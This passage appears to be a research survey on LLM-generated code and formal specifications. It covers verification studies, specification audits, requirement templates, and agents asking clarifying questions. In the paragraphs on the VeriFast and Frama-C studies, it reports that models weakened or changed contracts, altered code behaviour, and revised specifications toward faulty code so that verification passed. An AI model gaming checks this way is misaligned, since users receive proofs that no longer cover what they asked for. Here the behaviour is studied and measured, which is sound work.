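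In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether specifications written by a model match the task, using 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests. They gave the model each program and its task description, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. They then used a verifier called Frama-C to try to prove that the program met the specification. If the specification is faithful to the task, the proof should fail for a faulty program. To find out why a faulty program passed or failed, the researchers ran the specifications on contest tests.

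| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that passed verification | 25.2% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| Faulty programs that passed verification | 3.7% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Faulty programs with a faithful specification | 26.0% | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| Wrong passes because the specification followed the fault | 27 | 36 | 48 |
| Wrong passes because the specification was too weak | 6 | 33 | 35 |

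When a faulty program passed, it was more often because the specification had copied the fault than because the specification was too weak. A copied rule is also harder to recognise than a vague one because it may look precise.

If correct and faulty programs are equally common beforehand, the first two rows imply that a program proved to meet GPT-5.5's specification has about an 87 percent chance of being correct (25.2 / (25.2 + 3.7) = 0.87), compared with only about 61 percent for GPT-5.4-mini's. A failed proof is weak evidence of a fault, because most correct programs failed too.

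The same models did better without formal proofs. HoarePrompt has a model reason about a program's states in plain language. With this method, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5 percent of the correct programs and 6.4 percent of the faulty ones in a sample of 557.

These results probably understate what current systems can do. Wang, Chen and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode and allowed only one attempt in the main experiment. They also couldn't classify GPT-5.5's specifications for a third of the faulty programs, often because the specifications were too complex for the automatic checks. Some of these unclassified specifications may have been faithful.

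When the models could revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's response, GPT-5.5's successes on correct programs rose from 110 to 166, but the number of faithful specifications on faulty programs fell slightly, from 256 to 251. A failed proof is a useful reason to revise the specification if the code is correct, but if the code is faulty, the proof may have failed because the specification is right, and revising it can bring it closer to the faulty behaviour.

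Models can also change a contract someone has already written. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to complete the specifications of 303 C functions so that the verifier VeriFast would accept them. Each function came in three versions, one with its behaviour described in English and two with formal contracts at different levels of detail. The models kept the meaning of 87 percent of the 2,727 contracts, strengthened 5 percent, weakened 4 percent and changed 3 percent in other ways. Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from English descriptions. The models also altered the code's behaviour in 9 percent of cases.

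A verified result can therefore apply to a different contract or program from the one the user supplied. A tool can prevent this by locking both, as Ganguly and colleagues do with the theorem. However, Fan and colleagues point out that some programs can't pass verification until someone changes the code or strengthens the contract. Locking the contract is also impossible when the intended behaviour is described only in English, because no formal contract exists.

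### Does proof remove mismatch?

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides notation that can express the case for formal proof as a remedy for specification mismatch. Let U be the set of programs that the requester would accept, and ⟦s⟧ the set of programs that meet a specification s.

1. The requester's intention determines U.
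2. The specification s has an exact meaning, which determines ⟦s⟧.
3. A proof shows that the program p belongs to ⟦s⟧.
4. Every program in ⟦s⟧ also belongs to U.
5. Therefore p belongs to U, and it isn't a mismatch.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is harmless even if the requester has no view on some inputs, because U then includes programs that treat those inputs differently. The second is true of any well-designed formal language. The third depends on the verifier and on how accurately it models the computer, but people can test and improve those tools once for everybody.

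Mismatch can return if the fourth premise, that s isn't too weak, is false, and Councilman and colleagues expect it to be false in many cases. In their example, a user who asks for a file to be created at a certain path probably has views about its contents, its owner and who may read it, but a specification based on the request includes none of them. ⟦s⟧ is then larger than U, so a proof rules out only some of the unwanted programs. No tool alone can check the fourth premise, because U exists only in the user's mind. Lahiri likewise argues that only the user can ultimately confirm a specification.

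Supporters of formal methods can reply that confirming a short specification is easier than reviewing code. A contract for sorting only has to require that the result be in order and contain the same values as the input, however complicated the algorithm is. The contract can also stay the same when someone rewrites the code. In *VERINA*, the typical specification has 4 lines and the typical program has 9, although the longest specification (62 lines) is longer than the longest program (38 lines).

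Short specifications can still mislead. Fan and colleagues illustrate VeriFast with the C function `append_tail`, which adds a value to the end of a linked list. Its contract requires the function to receive a list without cycles and return one. The contract helps rule out memory errors, but a function that returned the old list unchanged would also satisfy it. A reader could easily assume from the function's name that the proof shows the value is appended.

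Experts also make many mistakes in specifications. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 10 percent of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny benchmark, and they found errors or ambiguities in another 18 percent. A rough comparison with code is possible for HumanEval, whose original Python solutions had defects in 18 of 164 tasks. The CLEVER audit found faults in 80 of 161 Lean specifications for largely the same tasks. The two audits used different methods, and writing a specification isn't the same as reviewing one, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that people find specifications easier to get right than code.

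Most people who request code can't read Lean or Dafny, so Councilman and colleagues designed a formal language that resembles English for Ansible, a system for configuring computers. The user confirms the formal version of the request, and a verifier checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83 percent of the correct programs and identified 92 percent of the wrong ones. This approach should work best in a narrow field, where a small vocabulary covers most requests.

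Zeng and colleagues propose translating a specification back into ordinary English. This works in any field but can reintroduce the ambiguity. For example, "Returns the largest value in the list" fairly summarizes both contracts for MBPP task 294.

The reply is therefore only partly convincing. A specification can reduce the amount to review, but the reader has to imagine any rules that are missing from it. A concrete result is easier to judge. Few people would notice the missing half of `<==>`, but it is easy to see that `[]` is the wrong answer for two lists that share a 2 and a 3.

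### Verified software in late 2026

AI systems can now do nearly all the proving for small programs with a given specification. Besides *VERINA*, Ganguly and colleagues' system resolved 597 of 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a benchmark of statements from existing verification projects. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

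Proofs remain harder for programs with the details of real machine code. Ganguly and colleagues had models write Rust solutions to programming exercises, translated them into Lean and generated statements about them to prove. The proofs had to deal with numbers of limited size, possible crashes and data that changes in place. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1 percent of statements about special cases but only 31.0 percent of those that gave a full contract. The programs were single functions, not whole applications.

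Specifications are now at least as much of an obstacle as proofs. *VeriBench*, a 2026 benchmark in Lean, measured how much of the reference theorems three coding agents covered with their own, and none scored above 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CLEVER audit found that nearly all specifications were valid, but validity differs from coverage, since a theorem can be true and relevant while leaving out most of what the reference requires. The group that produced the VeriContest proofs also verifies software for customers, and it does not yet know how far its results will carry over to that work, where it has to write the specifications from scratch.

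Better models should make fewer translation errors, such as writing "and" in place of "if", but they can't settle which of several valid readings a requester meant. In the CLEVER audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to list every admissible reading of a task, up to four, whenever its earlier specification hadn't matched the reference. Among the 80 tasks with sound references, this raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65. In 13 tasks, its specifications were defensible but never matched the equally defensible reference. Most of these differences concerned edge cases, such as an empty list.

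## Stating constraints and asking questions

A requester can specify in one sentence how the code should handle an empty list, either in the task description or in answer to a question. Including it in the description needs no special tools, but the requester has to think of the empty list first. If the question comes from the model, the model has to detect that something is missing.

### Writing out the constraints

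*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, November 2026) reports an experiment with 72 people who had taken a course in requirements engineering. Each person wrote one of two Python functions with the free version of ChatGPT-4o, which uses a model from 2024. One function suggests meeting times that fit around a day's calendar, and the other checks whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. The descriptions of both functions leave a lot open. For example, the first requires meetings to respect "typical working hours" but doesn't give the hours.

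A third of the participants started prompting straight away. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer template, which also covered invariants (properties that every valid result must have), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

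| | No template | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed tests, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Failed tests of invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failed tests for unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failed tests of other constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Failed tests of edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Failed tests of tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |
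| Participants' predicted pass rate minus the actual one | +23 points | +6 points | −22 points |

The short template made little difference, while the long one nearly halved the failures. Apart from the few tie-breaking failures, which disappeared with either template, broken invariants and unsupported assumptions fell the most. Even so, only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The three groups clearly differ in a simple comparison. In a model that adjusts for the task, the long template reduced failures by somewhere between 7 and 76 percent. This result is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

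Onagh and Nayebi wrote the hidden tests from the stated functionality and from "plausible domain rules", which also affects what the result means. Participants had no requester to consult, so someone who wrote that working hours run from 9 to 5 was guessing. The guess helped only if the tests used the same hours. The experiment therefore shows that a thorough template leads people to think of rules that others also find plausible. A requester who already knows the rules might benefit more from writing them down, but a newer model might guess more of the plausible rules without help, which would make the template less useful.

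Onagh and Nayebi also looked for the parts of a specification that best predicted success. Programs did better if the specification listed functional requirements, invariants or forbidden behaviour, and worse if it listed acceptance criteria. But in the published templates, only the long one asks for the first three, and only the short one asks for acceptance criteria. These correlations may therefore just reflect the difference between the groups.

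Participants then had to add a new rule, such as no meetings starting after 15:00 on Fridays. Eight of the revised programs failed tests that they had previously passed. Four came from the long-template group and failed four such tests in total, two came from the short-template group and failed nine, and two came from the group without a template and failed two. Eight programs are too few to show which approach makes changes safer. During the revision, the short-template group's score on a five-point scale of actual test results rose from 2.55 to 3.96, close to the long-template group's 4.13, so a second round of work may provide some of the same benefit as a longer template.

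Participants without a template overestimated their programs' pass rate by about 23 percentage points. Those with the long template underestimated it by 22 points, so they were more cautious but no more accurate. Underestimating is probably the better error, because someone who distrusts the code has a reason to check it.

### When more detail doesn't help

Two other studies from 2026 seem to contradict this result. Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, had four models write programs in Strudel, a language for making music in a web browser. Each request stated its requirements, such as a tempo or a range of notes for the bass. When the models also received a correct contract listing the same requirements in a structured format, the share of programs that met all of them fell from 23.17 percent to 18.67 percent. The contract helped with the timing and pitch of notes but reduced success on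 tempo by about 16 percentage points. Ding suggests that the models had trouble reconciling the two versions and translating the contract's units back into code.

Contracts were more useful after a program had failed. Ding's software ran the program, compared the result with the contract, and reported the exact fault (such as a drum starting an eighth of a cycle late) and the code responsible. With these reports, GLM-5.2 repaired 16.0 percent of 600 failed programs, compared with 5.2 percent when it received only a general message. DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 19.2 percent, compared with 4.3 percent.

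In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on task descriptions they had altered by making the wording vaguer, deleting a single constraint or adding typos. On HumanEval, the changes turned a passing program into a failing one 2.5 times as often as the reverse. On contest problems from LiveCodeBench, both outcomes were about equally common.

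One of the contest problems asks for the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. A model given the original description subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 for an example whose answer is 11. When Akli and colleagues deleted the upper limit on the length of a road, the model found the right method. They suggest that the limit, together with a warning about very large numbers, had led it to a familiar but wrong solution.

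This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from individual cases. Gains and losses could also be roughly equal because any small change in wording makes some borderline attempts pass and others fail. Akli and colleagues found 69 problems on which several models consistently improved, which suggests that chance doesn't explain every change. However, they picked these from 1,055 after seeing the results.

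The apparent conflict with Onagh and Nayebi is mostly not a real one, because the studies changed different things. The long template added rules that the description lacked, whereas Ding's contracts repeated rules already in the request. In the road problem, the deleted limit doesn't affect which answer is correct.

Other deleted constraints could still be inferred from the rest of the description. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Akli and colleagues deleted the words "distinct positive" but kept an example in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6). A careful reader can work out both missing words from this example, because there would be no smallest sum if negative numbers were allowed, and five 1s would give a sum of 5 if repeats were allowed.

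The two studies are good evidence against the broader claim that adding detail to a request always helps. Ding also found that fewer than a quarter of the programs satisfied every requirement even without the extra contract, so a program can still fail to meet a stated constraint.

A model may be able to correct its own misreading of a constraint that is already in the description. Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, have a model describe what its failed program does, compare this with the task description and restate whatever it got wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, solved 65.33 percent of a set of APPS problems this way, compared with 55.67 percent for the best of ten other methods. Because the model doesn't ask the requester anything, the method helps only with misreadings.

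### Specifications for 44 library modules

Experiments with short functions provide little evidence about usage constraints, such as the names that other code relies on. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes 44 Python modules that imitate popular libraries without depending on outside packages. For each module, a developer finalized a written specification before a language model, usually Claude or one of OpenAI's o-series, wrote the code. Ding and Stevens then ran human-written tests that the model hadn't seen.

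| Module | Hidden tests passed | What the specification left open |
|---|---|---|
| `yaml`, for a data format | 67 of 67 | Very little |
| `dotenv`, for configuration files | 53 of 56 | A few edge cases |
| `markdown`, for formatted text | 80 of 110 | Ambiguous or extended syntax |
| `retry`, for repeating failed operations | 7 of 36 | Names and types of parameters |
| `filelock`, for controlling access to files | 0 of 13 | Names and types of parameters |

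The code for `filelock` met its own specification but failed every hidden test. For 33 of 40 modules, the tests also tried to import names that the specification didn't require. Similarly, the tests for the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified required a helper function with a particular name. Such a name matters if existing code already uses it, but not in a new project.

Ding and Stevens conclude that adding detail to the specification improved these results more than switching to a stronger model did. The examples fit this conclusion but don't establish it. Ding and Stevens give no figures for the comparison between models, and they grouped the modules by completeness without measuring completeness separately. YAML is also a public standard, so the model may have learned many of its rules in training.

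The fixed specification also helped in review. Without one, reviewing models suggested changes to the intended behaviour, and compatibility with the original libraries fell by 5.5 percentage points. When each comment had to cite a clause of the specification, the models made about a fifth as many comments and compatibility didn't fall.

### How TiCoder chooses a question

A complete specification takes work, and much of it may cover points that the model would have got right anyway. TiCoder saves some of this work by asking only about inputs on which the model's own programs disagree:

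1. The model writes several programs for the request, along with some possible tests.
2. The software runs the programs and looks for tests on which their outputs differ.
3. It shows the user one of these tests and asks whether the expected result is right.
4. If the user says "yes", the software discards the programs that fail the test. If the user says "no", it discards those that pass. "Undef" (no view on this input) rules out nothing.
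5. The software repeats this with the remaining programs. The approved tests stay in the project to catch later mistakes.

Lahiri illustrates this with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. Suppose the model has written three programs. Program A returns each shared value once, B keeps every item of the first list that also occurs in the second, and C returns each shared value as many times as it occurs in the list with fewer copies of it.

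| Two lists | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` | `[2]` | `[2, 2]` | `[2, 2]` |
| `[2, 2]` and `[2, 3]` | `[2]` | `[2, 2]` | `[2]` |

A question about the first row would confirm the general idea but wouldn't distinguish between the programs. In Lahiri's example, the user rejects `[2, 2]` as the result for the second row, which leaves only A. If the user had accepted it, B and C would both remain, and a question about the third row would decide between them.

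In a 2024 study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about generated code from 40 to 84 percent, and the developers reported less mental effort. The study was small, its problems came from benchmarks, and its models are now several generations old. Its main finding probably still holds, though, because it is about people rather than models.

TiCoder's way of choosing questions fails if all the programs share the same wrong interpretation, as happens in semantic collapse. If every program returned each shared value once, their outputs would match on every input, and a user who wanted `[2, 2]` would never see the relevant question. TiCoder could show a test on which all the programs agree, and the user could reject it, but comparing the programs would not help TiCoder choose which of the many possible inputs to show.

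### Questions that disagreement doesn't reveal

ClarifyGPT, also from 2024, has the same weakness, because it too asks a question only when a model's programs produce different outputs. It can also ask too often, since a bug in one program is enough to make the outputs differ.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on 419 unclear tasks and 80 clear ones. Each unclear task comes with a list of the questions that would resolve it, and each method could ask at most five questions. The table shows the percentage of each method's questions that matched a new item on the list, and the percentage of the list that those questions covered.

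| Method | Questions that matched, GPT-5.5 | List covered, GPT-5.5 | Questions that matched, average of four models | List covered, average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 59 | 15 | 42 | 19 |
| Ask-or-Assume, where a second agent reviews the decision | 34 | 20 | 33 | 24 |
| ClarifyGPT | 20 | 29 | 17 | 28 |
| CONTRA | 50 | 37 | 45 | 38 |

When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, its questions were usually sensible but missed 85 percent of the items on the list. ClarifyGPT's questions covered more of the list, but four out of five matched no new items.

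Fang and colleagues' own method, CONTRA, starts from possible questions instead of disagreements:

1. The model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It drops any question that doesn't concern the required behaviour or that the description already answers.
3. It writes three programs for each of the two answers, and the software runs all six on at least seven inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it.
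4. If the two answers lead to different outputs on some input, the question stays on the list.
5. The model asks the remaining questions one at a time, and skips any that earlier answers have settled.

For MBPP task 294, a model's programs may all return the largest number, whether it is an integer or a decimal, so comparing them gives no reason to ask a question. With CONTRA, the model could propose the question "Do decimals count?" and write programs for both answers. Given `['a', 3, 4.5]`, the programs that count decimals would return 4.5 and the others would return 3, so the question would pass the check. The model still has to think of the question, but it no longer has to write both kinds of program by chance.

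CONTRA covered more than a third of the list on average, so it still missed most of the necessary questions. Its precision may be higher than reported, because a reasonable question that isn't on the list counts as unnecessary. The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement of which questions match those on the list, and they measure the questions rather than the finished programs.

### Do coding agents ask when they should?

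Agents can ask good questions when their instructions encourage it. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eleven models and agents on 2,250 tasks. They made the tasks from clear problems by removing the goal or technical requirements, or by replacing precise terms with vague ones. In conversations with a scripted user, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing requirements, Claude Opus 4.1 93 percent and CodeLlama 70B only 39 percent. GPT-5-Coder tended to combine several questions in one message and needed an average of 1.5 turns to recover a requirement. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 turns, and often identified a second gap only after the user had answered its first question.

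All the agents in *ClarEval* had instructions to ask for clarification, so the scores don't show whether they would have asked without them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives better evidence on that. Three models worked on simulated office tasks with missing information and could ask the user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. For the two models that asked, the first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time they could already have acted on a wrong assumption.

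An agent may also ask about the wrong gap in its instructions. Agents in *AM-Bench* seldom asked for clarification. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent had asked with the same agent's average result on the full task description. This recovered many unfinished tasks but left most violations of unstated constraints in place. Unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint usually doesn't stop an agent or give it a reason to ask.

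The strongest evidence that questions improve the finished software comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which adapted 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client without limit, then had to write the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67 percent of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60 percent.

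For two smaller models, Li, Wang and colleagues also measured pass rates without questions and with the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 percent of the tasks without asking questions, 49 percent after asking them and 75 percent with the complete requirements. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5, 39 and 71 percent. Asking questions therefore closed more than half of the gap for both models.

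Scores were very low when agents asked no questions, partly because the tests require a particular way of starting the software and particular input and output formats. A program can therefore fail even if the agent that wrote it understood the client's business. The agents had instructions to ask about these details.

Misunderstood answers were a smaller problem than missing ones. After the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, the models described it wrongly in only 2.8 to 6.4 percent of cases. However, the simulated client was given every requirement in advance, and a second model checked its replies before they reached the agent. Real clients are less prepared. In the original Upwork conversations, about 30 percent of the requirements missing from the first request emerged only after the first quarter of the conversation.
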